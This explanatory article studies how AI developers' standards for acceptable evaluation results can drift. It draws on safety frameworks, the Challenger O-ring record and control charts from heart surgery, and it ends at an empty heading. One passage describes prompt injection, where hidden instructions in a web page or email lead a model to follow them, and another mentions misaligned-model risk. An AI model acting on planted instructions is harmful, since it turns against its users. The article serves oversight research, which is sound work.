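# Detecting gradual drift in what AI developers treat as acceptable evaluation results

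## How the standard for an acceptable test result can move

Companies that build advanced AI models use tests called evaluations to check each new model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, then decide whether the results are good enough to release it. They base this decision on an acceptance rule, partly written down and partly habit, that determines which results stop a release. Acceptance drift is a gradual change in that rule, or in how people apply it, after which a company accepts a result it would once have treated as a problem.

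Factories and hospitals have used statistical charts for decades to catch changes too slow to notice from day to day. The same charts might work for release decisions if the people drawing them know what could be changing. A company's verdicts can change for several reasons, some of them good.

### From test result to release

A developer usually starts from a safety framework, which is a published policy covering severe risks, the tests for them and the safeguards they require. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, introduced the idea in 2023, and in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) it counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, for example,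 if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. Lawmakers have begun to ask for thresholds too. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, thresholds should be measurable, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess them, but both let the developer choose the level.

No test measures "meaningful assistance" directly, so developers rely on indirect tests. Many of these are rule-out tests, meaning that developers treat a failure as evidence that the model has not reached the threshold. A pass is much weaker evidence that it has, since a model can do well on a virology quiz and still be of little use in a laboratory. Once every new model passes, the test is saturated and can no longer rule out that a model has reached the threshold.

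The results appear in a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and the release decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages and includes very different kinds of evidence. For two long virology tasks, Anthropic had set a score of 0.80 as the mark of notable ability, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Other evidence comes from a red team, meaning people or programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic had experts work through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insight that a world-leading expert might offer). Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0.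 When experts using the same rubric disagree that widely about one model, a change in ratings from one year to the next may only mean that different people did the rating.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any release plans that follow from it. The officer's listed duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Both groups apply the rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* that a model at the High threshold stays undeployed until its risks are "sufficiently minimized". That standard depends mostly on the word "sufficiently", which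 two honest committees could interpret differently.

Anthropic has moved further from fixed pass marks. It writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and in its recommendations for the industry it calls instead for "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. That comes close to what engineers in other industries call a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A decent reason for this choice is that a list of deciding tests can become outdated within a model generation or two. But an argument has no pass mark, so a reader who compares this year's argument with last year's will struggle to tell whether the standard has dropped. Anthropic also ties its decisions only loosely to test results, describing its release of an earlier model, Claude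 Opus 4.5, as "informed by" the testing.

Someone looking for drift can examine how a developer handles individual anomalous findings, which is a smaller unit than the whole release decision. An anomalous finding is an occasional result that falls outside what the developer expected or had said it would accept. Somebody has to decide whether to fix the cause, add a safeguard, investigate further or accept the finding as it is. The recorded decision is called the disposition.

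### One score, two verdicts

Suppose a developer gives each new model 100 questions on laboratory work with viruses. Its policy calls for extra safeguards if the model answers more than 60 correctly, unless a review panel finds good reason to think the score overstates how much the model could help a real attacker. One year a model gets 64, and the panel holds the release until engineers have added the safeguards. The next year a new model also gets 64, and the company releases it without them.

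The models may differ in a way that the total doesn't show. If the older one earned its points on hands-on troubleshooting and the newer one on textbook facts, the panel may have been right both times.

Alternatively, the test may have changed. If the developer now allows ten attempts at each question instead of one, a score of 64 represents less ability than before. Less obvious changes are part of routine maintenance. For its September 2026 card, Anthropic updated a virology test to suit newer models and reported two older models' scores on both versions. Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, so their ranking reversed although neither model had changed. Anthropic does not consider these shifts meaningful, which is easy to accept here because all the scores are far above the experts' average of 0.221. But a shift of 0.04 could change the conclusion if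 a score were close to a limit.

The company may also have rewritten the rule to raise the limit from 60 to 70. Anyone can discover that by comparing the two versions of the policy, if the company publishes both.

Drift is hardest to see when the written standard stays the same but the panel's judgment changes. For example, a panel might reject the argument that a test's questions are too artificial to mean much, then accept the same argument a year later. The September 2026 card describes a real decision of this general type. With its safeguards removed, the model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as "inconclusive" because the test looked saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons may well be sound, but an outsider who sees only this decision cannot know whether Anthropic would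 have accepted them two years earlier.

The model, the test, the written rule and the judgement used to apply the rule can all differ between two releases. Acceptance drift is a change in the written rule or the judgement. A change in the model or the test can look like drift or hide it, as when a harder test lowers scores just as the panel is growing more lenient. To isolate the judgement by keeping everything else the same, the invented developer could give its current panel the file from the first year, unaltered except that the verdict is removed, and see whether the panel still holds the release. A past finding kept for this purpose is called an anchor case.

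Engineers more often use the word "drift" to mean a change in a deployed model's performance that occurs because the data it receives no longer resemble the data it was trained on. For example, a fraud detector trained on last year's frauds becomes less accurate as thieves change their methods, while the standard for judging it stays the same. Acceptance drift is a change in that standard, which can happen even when the model is stable.

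### Normalization of deviance

The best-known account of a shifting standard comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. Seven astronauts died when rubber seals failed, after years in which seals had come back damaged from earlier flights. Vaughan was looking for a case of organisational misconduct, and the presidential commission's report seemed to supply one because it listed broken rules. Vaughan (2004) recalls in *Theorizing disaster* that when she checked the most controversial of the alleged violations against NASA's own procedures, she found that the managers had followed the rules. She concluded that the disaster came from mistake rather than misconduct, and she called the process behind it the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to see departures from its own standard as normal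 because no disaster has followed.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains how people can come to discount danger signals without acting in bad faith. Some signals at NASA were mixed, in that a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, and engineers believed they had understood and fixed the problem. Some were weak, arising in circumstances so unusual that a repeat seemed unlikely. Others came so often that engineers took the repetition itself as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. NASA's four-tier review before each launch was adversarial and open to all, but it did not break the pattern, because the upper tiers depended on the project groups for their engineering analysis and so ratified what those groups had already concluded.

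In her account, NASA did halt flights for problems that were a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. Its standards slipped on ambiguous problems that the vehicle seemed to be tolerating. If AI companies resemble NASA in this, drift will be hard to detect in how they handle results that plainly cross a threshold, and easier to detect in how they handle borderline ones.

An extensive record of careful analysis does not prove that a standard has held. This is the most awkward part of the theory, and short versions tend to omit it. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book on a US government patient-safety site, describes a culture in which people minimised unwelcome test results, explained them away or dismissed them. In Vaughan's account, however, the engineers assessed the anomalies, attempted repairs and passed their evidence upward.

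*The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, by Johann Rehberger on the security blog Embrace The Red, uses the term in a different sense, for the growing habit of trusting what language models produce, especially when they can take actions on a user's behalf. His main concern is prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and the model that reads it follows them. Most of the time nothing bad happens, "temporary" shortcuts become the baseline, and companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), linking to the essay in a post with the same title, wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused economic harm that made headlines. Rehberger writes about how companies build and use products, not about capability thresholds or release panels, but the reasoning from past luck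 to present safety is the same.

### Four pressures on the standard

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's idea to AI developers. It takes four mechanisms from research on organisational failure. The first is production pressure, which makes safety work look like an obstacle, until the burden of proof shifts from those claiming safety to those urging caution. The second is false assurance from prior success, in which people treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety, so each uneventful release makes the next easier to approve. The third is what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, in which hierarchy and division of labour obscure the seriousness of a problem from those who could act on it, even though nobody is hiding anything. Finally, independent oversight erodes and loses its value as regulators and the companies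 they regulate become more collaborative.

The evidence that these four pressures operate in AI is uneven. Oversight is the easiest to verify, since developers write their own frameworks and do much of their own testing; Anthropic ran most of the evaluations for its September 2026 card in-house. Production pressure is plausible, but Barkett and colleagues rely on theoretical and historical writing about technological races and cite no record of an actual release decision. Their evidence for structural secrecy is mostly the public departures of safety researchers who complained that products came first. The paper's three historical cases (*Challenger*, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes) all ended in disaster, and Barkett and colleagues accept that such cases cannot show how often these dynamics end in failure. The sample would exclude any organisation that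 faced all four pressures and kept its standard.

Barkett and colleagues also list ways in which the analogy is weak. An engineer can take a seal out of a booster and measure the erosion, but an AI evaluator often cannot tell whether an odd behaviour is an anomaly. AI developers also employ large safety teams and have read about these failures, which was much less true of NASA or Boeing. Barkett and colleagues answer that awareness does not help while the structures remain, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. Deviance also has to be judged against a standard, and a young industry has no mature one, so current practice tends to become the baseline. A company's own earlier promises are probably the best available substitute.

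### Learning or normalization

Barkett and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence of normalization. It would produce resignations, revised policies and gaps between test scores and real-world safety, but these also fit "organizations learning and adapting under difficult conditions". A company may publish almost the same statement whether it dropped a test because it was worthless or because it was inconvenient.

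One proposed way to tell learning from normalization is to look at timing. Learning should follow new safety information, while normalization should follow competitive events, such as a rival's launch. A researcher would collect successive versions of companies' safety frameworks and model cards, code the direction of each change, and compare the timing of the changes with a dated list of incidents and competitive moves. Normalization should make the language more permissive and further entrench the clauses that allow for competitors. Learning should lead companies to qualify or strengthen their thresholds.

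It will take considerable interpretation to tell learning from drift. In the September 2026 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing its increased uncertainty after disclosures about model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The change followed safety information and made the company look worse, as we would expect if it reflected learning. But Anthropic also released the model, and so accepted a risk one step higher on its own scale than the one it had previously reported.

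The timing test has other weaknesses. A rival's stronger model is both a competitive event and evidence about what models can do. Companies may also cite competition as a safety reason, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its policy in February 2026 and argued that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers could end up setting the pace. Loosening a limit can be correct when the limit was based on a bad test. Finally, Anthropic's changelog lists only nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, so one or two coincidences could decide the result.

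The most important limitation of policy revisions is that they record only changes to the written rule. A panel can accept an argument this year that it rejected last year without any change to the policy. Detecting that shift requires a series of decisions on the same kind of finding, with the reasons people gave at the time. NASA left such a record in the Challenger case, and the National Archives hold more than 122,000 pages of it. Vaughan used these documents and the investigators' interviews to trace the agency's judgements about the rocket boosters over nearly a decade.

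## O-ring damage on the Space Shuttle, 1981 to 1986

After almost every shuttle flight, NASA recovered the two solid-fuel boosters and engineers took them apart. Managers then decided in a chain of Flight Readiness Reviews whether any damage to the seals should delay the next launch. The reviews started at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, and went up through NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center to headquarters. This process left a history of test results for the seals, most of them followed by a written decision.

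### The first limit was zero

Each booster was a stack of steel cases. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each field joint between two cases, and another pair sealed the nozzle joint at the lower end. The primary ring had to hold back the burning gas, and the secondary ring was a backup. A layer of putty shielded both. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, in *An Accident Rooted in History* (1986), found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

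Engineers doubted the design before the first flight. In 1977 they filled a case with water at about one and a half times the motor's pressure and saw the joint open slightly, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that it would close. An open joint could leave the secondary O-ring, which was the backup seal, with nothing to press against. Marshall engineers objected in writing in 1978 and 1979, but Thiokol doubted that the movement would cause significant problems. In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the field joint as a single point of failure, meaning that NASA could no longer count on the backup. Headquarters waived the shuttle programme's requirement for a backup in March 1983.

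On the second flight, STS-2, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring in a field joint to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody raised the damage in the reviews for the next flight or entered it in Marshall's problem-tracking system.

### Fourteen flights with heat or erosion

The table covers every flight before *Challenger*'s last on which engineers found heat damage, erosion or escaped gas in a field or nozzle joint. It gives the depth of erosion in inches at the worst point on a primary ring. The depths come from the Commission's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, an appendix to the same report.

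| Flight | Launch | Field joint | Nozzle joint | Gas past a primary ring | What managers recorded at later reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | Nov 1981 | 0.053 | none | no | nothing |
| STS-6 | Apr 1983 | none | heat only | no | nothing |
| 41-B | Feb 1984 | 0.040 | 0.039 | no | "acceptable" |
| 41-C | Apr 1984 | heat only | 0.034 | no | discussed at a low level, not at headquarters |
| 41-D | Aug 1984 | 0.028 | 0.046 | yes | "allowable" |
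| 51-C | Jan 1985 | 0.038 | none | yes | "acceptable risk" |
| 51-D | Apr 1985 | none | 0.068 | no | nothing |
| 51-B | Apr 1985 | none | 0.171 | yes | "closed" |
| 51-G | Jun 1985 | none | 0.023 | yes | nothing |
| 51-F | Jul 1985 | none | heat only | no | no damage |
| 51-I | Aug 1985 | none | 0.064 | no | "within experience base" |
| 61-A | Oct 1985 | none | 0.075 | yes | "within previously accepted experience" |
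| 61-B | Nov 1985 | none | 0.039 | yes | headquarters told of no anomalies |
| 61-C | Jan 1986 | 0.004 | 0.011 | yes | headquarters told of no anomalies |

Ten other flights preceded the accident. Nine came back with undamaged seals, and the boosters from the tenth, STS-4, sank.

### From "acceptable" to "within experience base"

O-ring erosion first came up in a readiness review in March 1984, after 41-B returned with damage in two joints. Thiokol attributed the damage to holes in the putty, which let through narrow jets of gas that burned the ring where they struck it. It calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed at about three times the motor's pressure. Headquarters approved the next flight on that basis, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". Gas was never supposed to reach the rings,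 but NASA now tolerated erosion of up to 0.090 inches, about 5% less than the test ring had survived.

Keith Coates, an engineer at Marshall, complained that Thiokol had not addressed how 0.065 inches of erosion would affect sealing, and called its plans for resolving the problem "very weak". Headquarters ordered a review of the seals but classed it as outside the readiness process, so the next flight did not have to wait for it. By the time Thiokol delivered its full response in August 1985, the shuttle had flown nine more times.

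On mission 41-D, soot got past a primary O-ring for the first time in flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, then began to describe erosion as "allowable". On 51-C, gas passed the primary rings in four joints and heated a secondary ring. For the review that followed, Thiokol presented an 18-page analysis at Marshall, but Mulloy took only a chart or two to headquarters. One stated reason for accepting the risk was "redundancy", although NASA had officially stopped relying on the secondary ring as a backup two years before.

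By the autumn of 1985, the standard phrase was "within experience base". This was the weakest rule, because each accepted finding enlarged the base for judging the next. Before the severe damage on 51-B was discovered, the maximum possible erosion had been calculated with a revised model as 0.070 inches. The nozzle ring on 61-A lost 0.075 inches, and Mulloy reported it as within accepted experience, presumably because NASA had by then accepted erosion of 0.171 inches.

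At the hearings Mulloy defended the margin differently. Tests had shown that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, and the worst field-joint erosion had been 0.053 inches. He called this a margin of two and a half. That figure compares the ring's strength with the worst damage that had occurred so far. When Commission staff pointed out that the reviews had relied on a comparison of 0.090 with 0.095 inches, he agreed.

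### The launch constraint

In June 1985, two months after flight 51-B, engineers opened its left nozzle joint. The primary ring had never sealed, and gas had eroded the secondary ring by 0.032 inches. Mulloy told the Commission that this was "a new and significant event" that his team "certainly did not understand". He placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, then waived it for six flights in a row, from 51-F to 61-C.

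Mulloy's reason concerned the leak check, in which technicians applied air pressure between the two rings before launch. At 100 pounds per square inch, the putty could hide a primary ring that was not sealing, and he concluded that this had happened on 51-B. At 200 pounds, the air would always blow through the putty and expose a bad ring, so NASA raised the pressure. This was a sensible remedy for a ring that had never sealed, but the air also left holes in the putty, which Mulloy himself believed were the main cause of erosion. Nozzle rings were damaged on 12% of flights when the nozzle check used its original 50 pounds, 56% at 100 pounds, and 88% at 200 pounds.

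Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why the failed prediction for the nozzle joint had not made him doubt the similar prediction for the field joint. He replied that the field joints already had the stronger leak check. He had put no constraint on the field joints, and one of them failed on *Challenger*.

In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem, although its engineers were still looking for a fix. When Chairman William Rogers later asked Brian Russell, who had drafted the request, why anyone would close it at that point, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff recorded the problem as closed in the tracking system, which Mulloy said was a mistake because he had rejected the closure. The launch constraint therefore did not come up in the reviews for *Challenger*'s last flight, and nobody signed a waiver.

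### Feynman's objection

The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, rejected the idea that partial damage could demonstrate a safety margin. NASA officials had claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion on 51-C reached a third of the ring's radius, and in an experiment a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman compared this to a bridge built to carry three times its expected load, to allow for extra weight or flawed material. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The rings were not designed to erode, so erosion "was a clue that something was wrong".

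Feynman's argument depends on how poorly people understood the erosion. Wear on a brake pad isn't a design failure, because engineers planned for it and know its rate. Thiokol's erosion model was a curve fitted to data from a similar material, and Feynman found that some measurements were twice the fitted values and others were half. On that evidence alone, a ring could easily lose twice as much material as the model predicted.

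Feynman saw the same loosening of standards in the shuttle's main engines, where turbine blades kept cracking. The original rule certified an engine for a given running time only after two samples had each run twice that long without failure. NASA later certified blades for up to 1,375 seconds at full power, the running time at which the earliest cracks had appeared. It also stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only broken blades, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman granted that frequent inspection might make this safe, but NASA had given up the safety margin that the doubled running time provided.

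### Temperature and the missing flights

On the night before the launch, engineers and managers argued by telephone about whether to launch at a forecast temperature of 31°F. The coldest previous launch, 51-C, had been at 53°F. Their chart plotted the number of damage incidents against temperature for the seven flights with damaged field-joint rings. The points formed a rough U. 51-C had three incidents, but 61-A, at 75°F, had two, and those who favoured launching concluded that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect.

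The chart left out the flights without damage because people thought those flights carried no information about temperature. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, analyses this omission, and Cherry reprints its introduction in *Challenger* as a lesson for students. All sixteen undamaged flights had launched at 66°F or warmer. The full chart shows field-joint damage on every flight below 65°F and on only three of the warmer ones. Cherry wonders whether anyone would have misread even the partial chart if 61-A had had one damaged ring instead of two.

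Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used data from all 23 flights whose boosters NASA had recovered to model how the probability of O-ring damage changes with temperature. They estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F and at least a 2% chance at 60°F. The 31°F estimate needs some caution because it extrapolates to 22°F below the coldest flight in the data. A Thiokol bench test reported in June 1985 also found that O-rings sealed less well at lower temperatures. As the gap widened, a squeezed ring kept contact with the metal at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and had still not recovered after ten minutes at 50°F.

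The temperature pattern is clear only in the field joints. If nozzle joints are included, ten of the nineteen inspected flights at 66°F or above had heat damage or erosion, and the worst erosion on any flight occurred at 75°F. An engineer who looked at all the damage together had some reason to think cold was not the main problem.

An AI developer that logged only its anomalous findings would have the same gap in its records. To learn which conditions accompany bad results, it also needs to record the conditions under which it got ordinary results.

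### Damage counts against waiver counts

A count of damaged flights would have given a warning well before a count of waivers. Engineers could inspect the joints from eight of the first nine flights, and two of those eight had heat damage or erosion. The next three flights, 41-B, 41-C and 41-D, all had damage. If the earlier rate of one in four had still applied, the chance of damage on three flights in a row would have been about 1 in 64. Engineers could have calculated this by September 1984, ten months before Mulloy first waived the launch constraint.

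A chart of the worst erosion depth in the field joints would have wrongly suggested that the problem was easing, because the deepest erosion before the accident occurred on the second flight.

A more basic defect of the waiver count is that a waiver can exist only where someone has already set a limit. In 1984, when managers were moving from "acceptable" to "allowable", there was no launch constraint to waive. The 1983 waiver covered the missing backup for all later flights, so it would not have been counted again for each one. After July 1985 the count would have stayed at one per flight, which looks stable, and then fallen to zero for *Challenger* because of a clerical error.

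NASA raised the pressure of the field-joint leak check to 200 pounds per square inch with flight 41-B, and had switched to a new brand of putty the summer before. Those changes would be expected to increase damage even if the managers' judgement had stayed the same, so the rise in damage does not prove that anyone's standard had moved. In AI evaluation terms, both the system being tested and the test had changed.

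Managers let the shuttle keep flying after every finding, but the damage they accepted became more severe. They accepted erosion of a primary O-ring after STS-2, gas leaking past a primary ring after 41-D, heat on a secondary ring after 51-C, and erosion of a secondary ring after 51-B. By September 1984, a chart comparing the worst finding accepted so far with the limit in force before each flight would have shown the standard loosening.

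### Hindsight and the dispute over Vaughan's account

Choosing the right chart is much easier after the accident. According to Vaughan, more than 700 shuttle parts had the same criticality rating as the boosters, and someone watching a separate chart for each would have faced many false alarms. The danger of cold was also less prominent at the time than it is in later accounts. According to later NASA slides, the August 1985 briefing to headquarters did not cover it, and people thought another day as cold as the one before 51-C was improbable. Temperatures were in the low 40s at the first attempt to launch 61-C, and nobody raised a concern. NASA was also still trying to fix the joint, and in July 1985 it ordered steel for a redesigned version.

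Vaughan and the Commission disagree about what the paperwork means. Feynman was astonished by the phrase "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but Vaughan found it on charts for other shuttle parts too, and traced it to a standard procedure written before the first flight. The phrase alone is therefore poor evidence of drift. She also argues that a launch constraint required an extra review, not a halt, and that a waiver was a signed record that the review had happened.

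The documents only partly support Vaughan's point about waivers. A 1980 Marshall letter did allow a launch under a constraint if there was enough reason to conclude that the problem would not occur on that flight. Whether the problem recurred on the six flights with waivers depends on how it is defined. None had a primary ring that never sealed, but four had nozzle O-ring erosion. The Commission also found that Marshall had not reported the constraint to the next level of management, which NASA's rules required, and Vaughan's point does not address that failure.

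Vaughan is less convincing on the engineers' warnings. She says the Commission misrepresented a 1977 memo by Leon Ray of Marshall as calling the design unacceptable, when Ray had used the word for the option of "no change" to the design. But the Commission's chapter quotes the words "no change", and a 1979 memo that Ray wrote for his superior to sign called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable". She reads "catastrophe" in a July 1985 memo by the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly as a routine category in NASA's risk tables, but Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. His colleague Robert Ebeling told other members of the seal team that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had a fix, and testified that he had said this "not to the right people". The people who prepared the review charts probably disagreed more than the charts showed.

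Something similar happened with the foam that broke off the shuttle's external tank. Foam had struck the shuttle on earlier flights without disaster, and in 2003 a strike led to the loss of *Columbia*. A few days later the programme manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam and doubted that it was the cause, saying "We were comfortable with it." The investigation board compared the *Columbia* and *Challenger* accidents and found few differences in their organisational causes. Vaughan worked on the board's staff and the board drew on her book, so its agreement with her is not independent confirmation. After *Challenger*, NASA had begun recording all anomalies and analysing trends, but the programmes still funded the safety offices that were supposed to check them.

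## Heart surgery and the charts that detect slow change

To get a warning before an accident, people have to choose the chart, baseline and alarm limit in advance and accept some false alarms. Heart surgeons and statisticians took up this problem in the 1990s, after some hospitals were slow to notice that too many patients were dying. They borrowed methods from factories and applied them to surgeons' performance.

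### Shewhart's control chart

Walter Shewhart, a physicist and engineer at Bell Laboratories in the 1920s, wanted to separate ordinary variation in a factory's output from signs of trouble. Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues (2001) explain his idea with signatures. One of them signed his name five times under the same conditions, and the signatures differ slightly. This common-cause variation comes from the process itself, so reducing it requires changing how he writes every signature. A colleague forged the sixth signature, which looks clearly different. That difference has a special cause, which someone can look for and remove.

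Shewhart's control chart plots a measurement over time. Its centre line marks the average while the process is stable, and its control limits lie three standard deviations above and below that average. The standard deviation, written σ (sigma), measures how far observations typically fall from the average by chance. A point outside the limits is a reason to look for a special cause.

Someone using the chart can search for a cause when there is only chance variation, or dismiss a real change as chance. Wider limits make the first mistake rarer and the second more common. The usual measure of this trade-off is the average run length, the average number of observations before a chart signals. If the measurements follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and nothing has changed, each point has a 0.27% chance of falling outside three-sigma limits, so the average run length is 1/0.0027, or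 about 370, as SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* calculates. But one stable process in ten will give a false alarm within its first 39 observations.

The chart is slow to detect small shifts. If the average rises by one sigma, the upper limit is still two sigma above the new average, and only about 2.3% of points will cross it. The chart needs about 44 observations to signal, or more than three and a half years of monthly measurements. Two-sigma limits would cut the delay to about six observations but produce a false alarm every 22 observations. Mohammed and colleagues advise against such narrow limits in health care, where a false alarm can lead managers to blame whoever was closest to the failure.

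The delay arises because the chart's limits apply to each point separately. Ten slightly high readings in a row would be strong evidence of a shift, but none of them is high enough to cross a limit.

### Page's cumulative sum

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed what is now called the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up the evidence from successive observations. Each observation is first converted to a standard score, z, which is its distance from the target in standard deviations. An observation 1.2 standard deviations above the target has a z of 1.2.

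To test whether the average has risen by δ standard deviations, we can divide each observation's probability after such a rise by its probability without one. Taking the logarithm lets us add the evidence from separate observations. For a normal distribution, an observation z standard deviations above the original average gives δz − δ²/2, or δ(z − δ/2). The factor δ only changes the scale, so each observation can add z − k to the total, where k is half the shift we want to detect. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is 0.5, and the average contribution rises from −0.5 before the shift to +0.5 after it.

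A plain running total would sink a long way during a good period, and a later deterioration would have to make up all that ground before anyone noticed. Page's chart prevents this by never letting the sum fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), starting from S₀ = 0

The chart signals when S reaches a limit h. This version is one-sided, because it detects only increases.

In the invented example below, k is 0.5 and h is 4. The process is on target for three observations and then shifts upwards by about one sigma.

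| Observation | z | z − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 4.3 (alarm) |

At the second observation, 0.3 − 1.4 gives −1.1, so S returns to zero. The alarm sounds at the tenth, seven observations after the shift began. No single observation reached even two sigma, so a Shewhart chart would not have signaled. A running total without the reset would have been 3.1, still below the limit.

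The next table compares average run lengths. The CUSUM values come from the SAS Institute's *XCHART Statement* (1999), a manual for statistical software, and all use k = 0.5. A two-sided CUSUM runs a second sum to detect decreases.

| Chart | No change | Shift of 0.5σ | Shift of 1σ | Shift of 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, three-sigma | 370 | 155 | 44 | 2.0 |
| One-sided CUSUM, h = 4 | 335 | 27 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
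| One-sided CUSUM, h = 5 | 931 | 38 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| Two-sided CUSUM, h = 4 | 168 | 27 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| Two-sided CUSUM, h = 5 | 465 | 38 | 10.4 | 2.6 |

The fairest comparison is between the Shewhart chart and the two-sided CUSUM with h = 5, because both detect changes in either direction. The CUSUM gives fewer false alarms and detects a one-sigma shift about four times as fast, but the Shewhart chart detects a sudden three-sigma jump slightly sooner. Run lengths are measured in observations, not days. Ten observations take ten days on a production line sampled daily, but could take years for a company that charts one release decision per model.

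### A run of deaths at one hospital

Marc de Leval, a heart surgeon at Great Ormond Street children's hospital in London, published an analysis of his own failures. Between June 1987 and February 1993 he performed 104 arterial switch operations on newborns whose two main arteries were connected to the wrong sides of the heart. Only one of the first 52 patients died. Then patients 53, 55, 59, 63, 64, 67 and 68 died. After patient 55, and again after patient 64, he visited a hospital with a low death rate. After patient 68 he retrained at another. One of the remaining 36 patients died.

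de Leval, Francois and colleagues (1994), in *Analysis of a cluster of surgical failures*, asked when a chart would have raised the alarm. They used an older relative of Page's chart, a sequential test that does not reset at zero. It compared an acceptable death rate of 2% with an unacceptable one of 5%. In effect, the test allowed 0.033 deaths per operation and triggered an alarm when the total exceeded this allowance by about 3.1 deaths. The lower limit for an "alert" was about 1.5 deaths above the allowance. The alert would have come at patient 59 and the alarm at patient 64, when six babies had died and the allowance was 2.1.

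The surgeon was already worried enough to visit another hospital after patient 55, so the chart of deaths would have signalled only after he was concerned. Page's reset would have helped a little. With the same scores and alarm limit, the chart would then have signalled by patient 63.

A chart that counted near misses as well as deaths would have given a much earlier warning. De Leval and colleagues borrowed the idea of a near miss from aviation and applied it to any patient who had to go back on the heart-lung machine after an attempt to take them off it. With limits of 5% and 10%, the combined chart would have given an alert at patient 49, before the run of deaths began, and an alarm at patient 59. Near misses are more common than deaths, so evidence accumulates faster. The early results had looked better than they were because some of the surviving babies had come close to dying.

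They also compared the deaths with predictions from a study of many hospitals. By patient 50, the predicted total was 3.5 deaths and the actual total was one. By patient 59, three of the surgeon's last seven patients had died, but the two totals were equal, so someone who looked only at the overall difference would have concluded that he was performing exactly as expected. His good start had hidden the deterioration, a problem that Page's reset avoids.

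The surgeon faced a similar choice when he told parents the risk. Before operating on patient 65, he could truthfully have said that 4 of his last 10 patients had died, or 6 of his last 64. Weighted averages that discount older cases put the risk anywhere from 21% to 48%, depending on how quickly the weights fall. These averages can't determine how much of the past is still relevant, so someone has to decide that before looking at the results.

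Some of these findings rely heavily on hindsight. De Leval and colleagues calculate that a surgeon with a true death rate of 5% would have about a 6 in a million chance of seven deaths in 16 operations. However, they chose that run of 16 because it began and ended with a death, which makes the probability look more extreme than it should. They also chose the limits and the definition of a near miss after the series was complete.

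Finding the cause was harder than detecting the change. The drug phenoxybenzamine seemed to protect patients, and the surgeon had used it less after his visits to the better hospital. Its absence appeared to explain about half of the extra risk in the middle third of the series, and no other measured factor explained the rest. The paper attributes the rest to poor performance that retraining corrected. This is plausible, but a surgeon who changes his methods after his worst run would probably have had better results even without the change.

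### Bristol and Harold Shipman

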